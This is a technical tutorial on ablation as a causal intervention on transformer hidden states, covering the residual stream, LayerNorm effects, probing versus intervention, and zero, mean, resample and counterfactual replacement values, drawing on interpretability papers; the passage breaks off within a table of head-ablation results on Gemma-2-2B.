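# Ablation as a causal intervention on transformer hidden states, with TransformerLens hooks

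## The residual stream and what it means to intervene on it

Ablation means removing part of a trained neural network and measuring how the output changes. In a transformer, researchers usually leave the weights alone and overwrite a value that the model computes during a run, such as the output of one attention head or the vector for one token halfway through the layers. The rest of the run then proceeds with the new value. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library, supports this with hooks, which are functions that a user attaches to named points inside the model.

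In machine learning, "ablation" more commonly refers to an ablation study, which compares a new system with and without one of its modules. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that such studies mostly serve to justify a design choice after the fact, whereas ablation in the sense borrowed from neuroscience disables components to find out what they do. Ablating hidden states is ablation in the neuroscientific sense.

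### From tokens to logits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary".

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position. This gives one vector per position, written h[0,t] for position t. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (12 in GPT-2 small), and each block adds an update to each vector. The vector that enters block l at position t is written h[l,t], and in a model with L blocks, h[L,t] is the output of the last one. This running vector is called the residual stream, or the hidden state.

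*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) made this view of transformers standard. On this account, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Because layers only add, what an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The stream vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

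Each block contains an attention layer, made up of several heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. For position t, a head computes a set of weights over the positions up to and including t, takes the weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at t. Only attention heads move information between positions, so in the example some head has to move the information about "Mary" from near the start of the sentence to the final "to". The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries just after the nonlinear function are the neurons.

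Textbooks describe attention as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results. Each head's contribution is therefore a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can ablate a head by removing its term without changing the others.

After the last block the model applies a final normalisation, LayerNorm, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U:

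```
logits[t] = W_U · LN_final(h[L,t])
```

This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Only the logits at the last position determine the prediction for the token after "to".

Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, we can also split the logits into one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The final LayerNorm complicates this slightly because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if we treat that number as a constant.

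### LayerNorm and the two kinds of block

No layer reads the raw stream. Each reads a normalised copy, while the stream itself carries on un-normalised. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to make training faster and more stable. For a vector x with d entries it is

```
μ  = (1/d) Σ x_i
σ² = (1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²
LN(x)_i = γ_i · (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_i
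```

where γ and β are learned vectors. The small constant ε guards against division by zero; Ba and colleagues wrote the formula without it, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. The mean and variance come from one vector at one position, so no other token enters into them. Multiplying x by a positive constant leaves the output the same, apart from the effect of ε. A layer therefore receives the direction of the centred stream and almost nothing about its length, which complicates matters once part of the vector has gone. Some newer models, Llama 2 among them, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction of the mean.

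In GPT-2 and most models like it the two layers of a block run one after the other. With the position index dropped, a sequential block computes

```
mid[l] = h[l] + Attn(LN1 h[l])
h[l+1] = mid[l] + MLP(LN2 mid[l])
```

A parallel block feeds both layers from the same input:

```
h[l+1] = h[l] + Attn(LN1 h[l]) + MLP(LN2 h[l])
```

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) uses the parallel form for speed. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips must exchange results for every addition to the stream, and a parallel block needs one exchange instead of the sequential block's two. An earlier codebase had gained 15% in throughput this way, with comparable loss early in training. The two separate LayerNorms were a mistake. The team had meant to use LN1 for both layers and noticed the error too late to restart training, but in later small-scale tests it made no difference to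 performance. The Pythia models have the same parallel layout.

An intervention affects different layers depending on whether the block is sequential or parallel. Suppose a researcher removes the output of the attention layer in block 5. In a sequential block, the MLP of block 5 reads mid[5], so its input changes. In a parallel block, the MLP reads h[5], which the removal does not change, so the first layers to receive the altered stream are those in block 6.

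### Overriding one equation

A forward pass is a list of equations, each of which computes one value from earlier ones, so it is a causal model in the technical sense. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model as a set of variables and one mechanism per variable, a function that fixes its value given the others. In a transformer, the variables are the input tokens, every h[l,t], every head output, every neuron and the logits, and the mechanisms are the equations above. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example with two hidden layers: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). This network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention determine every other value.

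An intervention replaces one of these equations and keeps the rest. The simplest kind, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention, sets the variable to a constant. For example, setting H₂ to zero replaces H₂ = f₂(H₁) with H₂ = 0 and leaves f₁ and f₃ unchanged. This is usually written do(H₂ := 0), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. A soft intervention substitutes a different function, so the new value may still depend on the input. Ablations can be either hard or soft interventions.

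Overriding one component's output leaves the equations of the other components unchanged, but the values downstream change. Suppose the residual stream is a single number, starting at 3. Block 0 adds twice its input, bringing the stream from 3 to 9. Block 1 subtracts a third of its input, so the output is 6. If we override block 0's output with zero, the stream entering block 1 is 3, so block 1 subtracts 1 and the output is 2. Block 0 had contributed 6, but removing it lowers the output by only 4, because block 1 applies the same equation to a smaller input and subtracts 1 instead of 3.

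The effect of an override depends on its location in the model as well as its value. Replacing one head's output removes one term from the sum. Replacing h[l,t] erases everything the embedding and the first l blocks wrote to the stream, but only at position t. If the researcher overwrites the stream at the final "to" before block 5, the vectors at "Mary" and "John" remain intact, and heads in block 5 and later can still read the name from those positions.

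Geiger and colleagues note that neural networks are unusual because researchers can measure and set their small-scale variables exactly, as often as they like, and rerun the same input with a single value changed. Researchers studying the weather, an economy or a brain can't measure or set such variables exactly.

### Why not simply look?

Recording the hidden states and checking what they correlate with takes less work than intervening on them. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in model activations.

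Suppose a probe reads h[6,t] and predicts with high accuracy whether the token at t is a noun or a verb. This accuracy does not establish that the model represents grammatical category at that depth or relies on it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses this example to explain that the probe may have learned which word the token is, which usually gives away its category. The activation and the label would then correlate because both depend on the word's identity. Even if the model does represent category separately, later layers may ignore it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a disconnect between probe and model. The two are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy does not indicate whether the model uses the property in its own predictions.

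An intervention can test whether the model uses the grammatical information in h[6,t] by removing it, running blocks 6 and up as usual, and checking whether next-word prediction gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did roughly this for parts of speech and syntactic relations. According to Belinkov's summary, high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large drop in performance after removal. Belinkov also cites an earlier experiment in which changing the hidden states along a probe's gradients improved a language model's subject–verb agreement, which showed that the probe had found information the model used. Probing alone could not have distinguished these two cases.

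*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that evidence from one rung of Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions does not justify a claim on a higher rung. Association is the bottom rung, and intervention is the next one up. A probe is evidence that a property is decodable from a layer, which is an association. To support the claim that changing the layer changes the output, we need to compare the normal run with a run under do(h := h̃), where h̃ is the replacement value.

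### Measuring the change

That comparison needs a number. Four are in common use:

- The logit of a token is its score before the softmax.
- The loss is −log p(correct next token), usually averaged over many positions; higher is worse.
- The KL divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over all tokens v, measures how far the altered distribution q has moved from the normal one p.
- The logit difference is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

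In the example, the logit difference is logit(Mary) − logit(John). Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts of this kind, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives weight to continuations that are not names. The logit difference measures only the choice between Mary and John, so it doesn't change when both logits rise or fall by the same amount. KL divergence, by contrast, requires no right answer and registers any change in the distribution, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

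The effect of an ablation is the chosen measure's value in the altered run minus its value in the normal run, averaged over a set of prompts.

### Where ablation came from

Ablation comes from lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage a region of the brain, or study patients with such damage, and infer the region's function from what the subject can no longer do. Allen Newell introduced the word "ablation" to artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) applied the lesion method to a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, disabling its hidden units one at a time by setting their incoming weights to zero. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when one unit was disabled and by 1.4 when another was. Disabling units in pairs lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the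 two single effects, a first sign that units can compensate for the loss of others.

A second line of work removed attention heads to make models smaller. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and turned heads off in a trained English–French translation model. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. The other 88 may still matter in combination. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, translation quality held until about 20% were gone and then fell sharply. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used learned switches to prune a much larger share, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian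 model for a loss of 0.15 BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100. The heads that survived longest tended to have recognisable linguistic roles.

Circuits research aims to explain a behaviour by the particular components that produce it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced the framework for this work and discovered induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A year later, Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John behaviour to 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They tested this account by ablating heads, replacing their outputs with average values rather than zeros.

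Researchers still use head ablation to debate what induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues had credited these heads with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, in very small models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the effects of ablating induction heads and "function-vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, and concluded that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. However, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that, with 9% of heads ablated, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing along the text. In models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly, losing induction heads eventually did more damage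 than losing function-vector heads.

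## What makes a function on the residual stream an ablation

Models process prompts in batches, so the hidden states at a given depth form a tensor of shape (batch, position, d_model), with one vector of d_model numbers for each token position in each prompt. An ablation is a function f that takes this tensor and returns another of the same shape, which the rest of the model uses instead. Many functions fit this description but ablate nothing, such as doubling every number or returning the tensor unchanged.

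Four choices determine f:

- the layer and activation, such as the stream entering block 5 or the output of one head in that block
- the token positions at which f changes anything
- the part of the vector it changes: all of it, some of its entries, or only what lies along a chosen direction
- the value that takes the place of the old one

The layer and activation, the positions and the part of the vector together make up the ablation site. In symbols:

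```
f(h)[b,t] = h[b,t] − P·h[b,t] + P·a[b,t]     if t is in S
f(h)[b,t] = h[b,t]                           otherwise
```

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, b indexes the prompts, S is the set of positions, a is the replacement, and P is a matrix that picks out the part to change. Setting P to the identity matrix replaces the whole vector, and the first line becomes f(h)[b,t] = a[b,t].

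*ReFT* (2024), which uses interventions to fine-tune models rather than explain them, describes each intervention by a layer, a set of positions and a function from one vector to another. In the tensor version, f can also exchange vectors between prompts in the same batch. Shuffling the batch takes little compute and gives each prompt a value from another prompt.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that specify an ablation in circuits research. These include whether every later layer receives the altered value or only one does, whether the run starts from the normal prompt or a corrupted one, and whether the researcher ablates the circuit or everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way.

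### Less information about the prompt

Like any intervention, an ablation leaves every equation outside its site as it was. The new value must also carry less information about the prompt than the old one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write M_A(x, a) for the model's output on input x when component A has the value a instead of its normal value A(x). They call an ablation total if

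```
M_ablated(X) = M_A(X, a)     with a statistically independent of X
```

and partial if a can depend on X. A vector of zeros, an average over a dataset and the value from a randomly drawn other prompt all qualify as total. The replacement may vary from run to run, as the randomly drawn one does, provided that knowing it tells us nothing about the current prompt.

Taken literally, the definition of partial ablation excludes nothing. Even a = A(x) qualifies because it depends on X, though it leaves the model unchanged. Requiring a to carry less information about X than A(X) does rules out this case. Mutual information, I(U;V), measures how much knowing U reduces our uncertainty about V, so we can write the requirement as I(a;X) < I(A(X);X). Total ablation is the extreme case, where I(a;X) = 0.

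A replacement value can accidentally depend on the prompt it is inserted into. Li and Janson averaged activations separately for each token position, over prompts of different lengths, but pooled the later positions to avoid this problem. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so without pooling, the average there would be that prompt's own activation, and inserting it would remove nothing.

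An ablation can also fail to remove a property when f changes only part of the vector, because the rest may hold the same information in a different form. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction that a probe had found and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe matched the original accuracy in every case, so the property was still there. Anyone who claims to have removed a property needs to train a new probe after the ablation to check.

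### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can damage the output. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, and spoofing inserts misleading information.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. Normally it outputs the probabilities (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for x′. If the information in A disappeared, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the normal output. If we instead run the classifier on x but replace A's value with the one it has on x′, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the KL divergence is infinite.

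The inserted value can disrupt the model's computation even if it doesn't resemble any real input. It can also conflict with information from the other components, so later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, had to deal with spoofing when they studied Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Early in training, these models wrongly prefer the repeated name, John. To test whether certain heads cause this error, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with many different names. If they had used outputs from a single other prompt, the preference for John might have weakened either because the heads' contribution was gone or because the other prompt had introduced a rival name.

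They also replaced the whole stream at the second "John", which let them measure how much the inserted name mattered. One replacement came from a prompt with a different name at that position, and the other was a random vector of the same norm. At the low point of the 160-million-parameter model, the logit difference between Mary and John rose by 0.953 with the other name and by 0.920 with the random vector, so nearly all of the change came from disrupting the original state.

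Every total ablation of a component deletes all the information the component carries. If two total ablations of the same component do different amounts of damage, the difference must therefore come from spoofing.

Zeroing more positions can even do less harm. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then zeroed the whole residual stream at chosen positions. Accuracy was low when they zeroed only the full stops at layer 4, but high when they zeroed everything except the question mark. The question mark's vector was intact both times, so missing information can't explain the low accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the many other tokens "dilute" the question mark. In Li and Janson's terms, this looks more like spoofing than deletion.

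A change may also do damage just by being large. Replacing a value x with its average x̄ amounts to adding x̄ − x to the stream. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared this with adding the same vector with its entries shuffled, which leaves x in the stream and adds a disturbance of equal size. In MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines attention with a different kind of layer, the real ablation of a single block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled version reduced it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer with attention only, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version, so the content of the removed value mattered in that model.

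### Borderline cases

Several operations look much like ablations in code. The table sorts them by what the new value retains.

| Operation | New value | What it retains about the prompt | Ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by 0.5 | 0.5·h | everything | no |
| Adding noise | h + ε | less as the noise grows | partial |
| Steering | h + v | everything | no |
| Patching from a random prompt | h from that prompt | nothing | total |
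| Patching from a matched prompt | h from that prompt | whatever the two prompts share | partial |
| Masking attention | h itself, with some attention weights at 0 | everything, but some positions cannot read it | of a connection |
| Deleting a layer | 0 for the layer's write | nothing of that write | total, for the write |

Scaling by 0.5 destroys no information, because doubling the result restores the original. Li and Janson still call a value partially ablated when they replace it with the mixture α·A(x) + (1−α)·a, which is scaling by 0.5 if α = 0.5 and a = 0. They use the mixture so that gradient descent can move α gradually between keeping a connection and removing it. If a is constant, the mixture removes information about A(x) only when α = 0.

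Scaling still changes the output. If we halve the whole stream entering a parallel block, LayerNorm cancels the factor and the attention and MLP layers compute the same writes, but the block adds them to a stream half the size, so they are twice as large relative to what was already there. In a sequential block, only the attention write stays the same. The MLP's write changes because its input, the halved stream plus a full-sized attention write, is not a scaled copy of its normal input. Halving h[L], just before the final LayerNorm, leaves the logits unchanged apart from the effect of ε. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a sweep over ablation strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the strength multiplies what we subtract, 0.5 leaves half of the target, 1 removes it, and 1.5 leaves half of it with the sign reversed.

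Noise destroys some information, but never all of it. Li and Janson ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", where the model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise with three times the normal standard deviation to the embeddings of the subject ("Eiffel Tower") lowered this to 12.3%. Replacing those embeddings with a single trained constant lowered it to 8.7%, which suggests that the noise had left some information about the subject. The effect depends heavily on the noise level. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites evidence that the model can still recover the correct completion when the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiments.

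Steering adds a fixed vector v to h to change the output, for instance to make its tone more cheerful. Subtracting v would restore h, so no information is lost. An ablation is also an addition, but it adds a − h, which depends on h and cancels it. Geiger and colleagues warn that steering can push the stream into states that no input produces. It may even act on a part of the activation that has the same value for every input, so that copying that part from one prompt to another would have no effect. Successful steering shows that a researcher can control the model through v, but not whether the model uses that direction in normal operation.

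What patching removes depends on the source prompt. A value from a random other prompt is independent of the current prompt, so inserting it is a total ablation. A matched prompt makes the ablation more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of altering "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence type, whereas activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but keep the landmark. The patch removes what differs between the prompts, but it also inserts information from the source prompt, such as evidence for "Paris" from the Louvre prompt.

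Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the normal prompt into a run on the corrupted one to find out which of them restore the right answer. The information condition doesn't distinguish the two directions, because each replaces a value from the current prompt with one from another. Researchers use them to answer different questions, and Miller and colleagues note that "ablation" typically means the direction that destroys the signal. Usage is generally loose, though. Miller and colleagues treat patching as a type of ablation, while Heimersheim and Nanda count zero and mean ablation among the patching techniques.

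Masking attention acts on the attention weights, a tensor with one number for each pair of positions in each head, so it is not a function on the residual stream. If we zero the weight for the final "to" attending to "Mary", the vector at "Mary" stays intact and other positions can still attend to it. Miller and colleagues would call this ablating an edge of the model's graph rather than a node. If we mask before the softmax, the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Information about "Mary" can still reach "to" indirectly if one head copies it to a position in between and a later head copies it from there.

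Deleting a layer means setting h[l+1] = h[l], which zero-ablates everything the block writes, at every position. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) does this in a Qwen model, which also removes the block's feed-forward layer. In a Falcon model, whose blocks run two components in parallel, the paper zeroes the output of only one component. It cautions against comparing the sizes of the two effects.

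Deleting a layer's weights gives the same forward pass as patching out its output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes the two because patching alters a single computation, while a weight edit alters the parameters used in every computation. This difference matters when a model generates text over many passes. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares removing a layer for the whole generation with removing it only while the model processes the prompt. The prompt-only removal tests whether what the layer wrote at the prompt's positions still influences much later tokens.

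### One component's write or the whole stream

Deleting layer 5 and zeroing the stream at layer 5 sound alike, but they are very different operations. Suppose that at one position the embedding is (1, 0), block 0 writes (2, 1) and block 1 writes (0, 3). The stream entering block 2 is their sum, (3, 4). We can now do three things:

- Overwrite the stream entering block 2 with zeros. The result is (0, 0), and the embedding and both writes are gone.
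- Zero the write of block 0 when it is made. Block 1 then reads (1, 0) instead of (3, 1), so its own write will probably change too.
- Subtract the write of block 0 from the stream entering block 2. The result is (1, 3), because block 1 ran before the subtraction and its write stays as it was.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) subtracts an earlier layer's output from a later layer's input, then adds the earlier layer's output on a corrupted prompt. If this edit is applied only to the copy of the residual stream that the later layer reads, it changes the connection between those two layers without directly changing any other layer's input.

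In TransformerLens, the code for zeroing a layer's write and the code for zeroing the whole stream can differ only in the name of the hook point. Both versions run without an error, so using the wrong hook point is easy to miss.

The choice of positions also matters when ablating a single write. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the on/off switches of Michel and colleagues at every token position. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) zeroes the writes of selected heads only at the final position of the prompt. Zeroing a head at every position also removes what it wrote at earlier positions, where heads in later layers might have read it.

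Overwriting the whole stream at one position tests whether anything the model has gathered there by that depth matters, but it can't identify which part matters. After their experiment on the second "John", Dahiya and Blondin could not tell whether the harmful information was the repetition, the name itself or the contribution of a particular head. To find out, they turned to single heads and selected 21 of the 144 in the official 160-million-parameter model. Replacing the outputs of those 21 heads at the final token with their averages raised the logit difference by 0.804. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend starting with the stream and then moving to individual components.

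### Every position or only the last

Suppose f sets h[l,t] to the same constant c at every position of every prompt. The tokens can affect the output only through the stream, so the output no longer depends on them. In the next block, each attention head combines identical vectors with weights that sum to 1, so it returns that same vector whatever the weights are. The MLP layer then receives the same input at every position, so every position leaves the block with the same vector. This repeats in each later block, so the logits are the same for all prompts of all lengths.

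If c varies by position, the output can too, but it still can't depend on the words. If f copies the entire stream from another prompt of the same length, the model produces that prompt's output exactly.

Zeroing the whole residual stream at layer l reveals nothing about that layer in particular, because cutting later layers off from the prompt has the same result at any depth. In the work on bracket sequences, for example, the models have a 64-dimensional stream, and the experiments compare removing directions found by a probe with removing random ones. Removing 64 directions zeroes the whole stream in both cases, and the paper treats the resulting scores as noise.

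If f overwrites only the last position, T, the vectors at all earlier positions still depend on the prompt. In block l, each head at T computes its attention weights by comparing a query made from the vector at T with keys made from the vectors at T and earlier positions. The query now comes from c, so it is the same for every prompt, but the earlier keys and the value vectors that the head averages from those positions still vary. The head's output at T therefore depends on the prompt, and so does h[l+1,T]. The prediction is certain to be constant only if no attention layer follows the overwrite.

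How much the model recovers depends on how many blocks remain and on whether their heads retrieve the missing information. Chauhan and colleagues zeroed GPT-2's residual stream only at the question mark that ends the prompt. Accuracy was low when they did this in any of the last five of the twelve layers, which fits the argument because few blocks remain to retrieve the facts again. But accuracy was also low at layer 4, with seven blocks still to come, so the number of remaining blocks doesn't fully explain the results.

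To keep information from earlier tokens from reaching the last position, T, a researcher also has to ablate the attention writes there in every later block. Li and Janson left the state at T intact and replaced each later attention write there with a trained constant. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss relative to the normal output fell below 0.01 when they began the replacements around layer 35. By that depth, the state at T contained almost everything the model needed for its prediction.

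## What to put in place of the removed value

To overwrite a head's output, a researcher needs another vector to put there, and the measured effect can change several-fold with the choice. Write A(x) for a component's normal value on prompt x, and D for the set of prompts under study. Seven kinds of replacement are in common use:

| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) | Total? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
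| Zero | 0 | yes | none |
| Mean | average of A(x′) over all x′ in D | yes | one pass over D |
| Resample | A(x′) for one x′ drawn at random from D | yes | a second run per prompt, ideally with several draws |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched prompt | no | a second run per prompt, and writing the pairs |
| Counterfactual mean | average of A(π(x′)) over all x′ in D | yes | writing the pairs, and one pass over them |
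| Gaussian noise | A(x) + z, with z random | no | an estimate of how much A normally varies |
| Optimal | the constant a* that gives the lowest expected loss | yes | gradient descent for every component |

The two counterfactual kinds need a rule π that turns each prompt into a matched one, and someone has to invent that rule for every new task. The other five work on any set of prompts.

### Zero is not neutral

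Suppose a neuron outputs 10.2 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 9.8 when it is plural. Setting the output to either zero or its mean of 10 removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but zero changes the output by about 10 and the mean changes it by only 0.2. During training, the later layers always received a value close to 10 from this neuron, so they may rely on it as a fixed offset, which zero ablation also removes.

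*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during post-training for reasoning, puts this as a decomposition. A head's output is a reference mean plus a deviation that depends on the prompt:

```
A(x) = μ + δ(x)

zero ablation removes μ and δ(x)
mean ablation removes δ(x) only
```

Zero is a better choice for a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because the later layers have learned to handle zeros. Li and Janson agree but warn that dropout also trains a model to spread each computation over many redundant components, which makes the importance of any one component harder to interpret.

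Models often receive a fixed beginning-of-text token at the first position of the prompt, and heads may attend to it when nothing else in the prompt is relevant. Its vectors are the same for every prompt, so there is no information to remove. Li and Janson therefore leave that position unchanged even in zero ablation.

How much the offset matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to various grammatical contrasts in seven language models, once with zeros and once with a mean. In five of the models, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in those five models were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted nearly the same number and would be expected to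 give similar results. GPT-2's means were often clearly nonzero.

Zeroing the whole residual stream at a position, rather than one component's write, gives LayerNorm an unusual input. With every x_i = 0, the mean and variance are both zero:

```
LN(0)_i = γ_i · (0 − 0) / √(0 + ε) + β_i = β_i
```

If the hidden state is replaced with zeros, LayerNorm outputs its learned vector β for every prompt. A vector whose entries are all equal, such as (7, 7, …, 7), gives the same output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean and leaves zeros.

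If the researcher zeroes the stream just before the final LayerNorm, the logits are W_U · β, a fixed prediction that can favour some tokens over others. In a model with RMSNorm, the same hook function produces a uniform distribution if the unembedding has no bias. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write RMSNorm as γ_i · x_i divided by the square root of ε plus the mean of the squared entries. This formula has no β, so an all-zero stream stays zero, every logit is zero, and the softmax gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of GPT-2's size, the loss would then be log 50,257 ≈ 10.8 on every token.

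### The mean of what?

"Mean ablation" is underspecified unless you say which dataset the mean is computed over. The prompts about Mary and John all call for a name as the next word, so a component that signals "a name comes next" has much the same value on all of them. Averaging over these prompts keeps that signal and removes only what distinguishes one prompt from another, whereas averaging over ordinary web text would mostly remove the signal too.

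Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation determines the task under study. Zero ablation is suited to finding everything the model needs to complete the sentence. Replacing values with their mean over the task's own prompts is suited to finding the parts that pick the right name, given that the model will output a name. In a discussion of their work, they agreed that a mean over web text should work about as well as zeros for finding everything the model needs.

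Papers take the mean over different datasets. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's work on models in which most weights are zero, sets ablated nodes to their mean over the pretraining data. Li and Subramani average over corrupted versions of the task's prompts. The study of grammatical agreement averages over the last tokens of grammatical sentences. A reader needs to know which dataset the mean came from to interpret any of these results.

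The second decision is whether to average over positions as well:

```
per position:   μ[t] = average over prompts x of A(x)[t]
overall:        μ    = average over prompts x and positions t of A(x)[t]
```

Using a separate mean for each position preserves whatever depends only on position. This makes sense for prompts built from a template, where the same kind of word always appears in the same position. Li and Janson computed their per-position means from 20,000 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. In ordinary text, the fiftieth token could be anything, so there is less reason to use separate means, except near the start. When Li and Janson needed one vector for all positions, they averaged only over positions after the ninth, because early positions can have idiosyncratic values.

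Kousar and Zia encountered this distinction when they froze the internal parameters of Mamba layers, which process a sequence step by step instead of using attention. They froze each parameter at its average over images and positions, and separately at its average over images only. One parameter, the step size, acted mostly as a fixed profile over positions. Averaging over positions flattens this profile, and the resulting damage looks like lost information about the image, even though it comes from losing the profile.

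The dataset used to compute a mean can be small. Kousar and Zia used only 256 images. These were also in their test set of 50,000, but when they rescored every effect on 48,000 images outside all their reference sets, no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points.

### How often zero and mean disagree

When researchers ablate many components at once, or the most important ones, zero and mean ablation tend to give similar results. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six tasks. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell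 by 40.6 points under zero ablation and by 36.3 under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between random subsamples of the data.

Ablation methods whose results correlate highly can still disagree in individual cases. Li and Subramani also measured the extra accuracy lost by removing a circuit rather than randomly chosen components, as a fraction of normal accuracy. For one set of neuron circuits in two Llama models, this figure was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation, but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

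A single head can show a much larger gap, as a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B illustrates. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few directions out of thousands of learned ones, called features. One feature at layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find the head behind it, the experimenter ablated heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 sequences in which a token A was followed by B and then appeared again:

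| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

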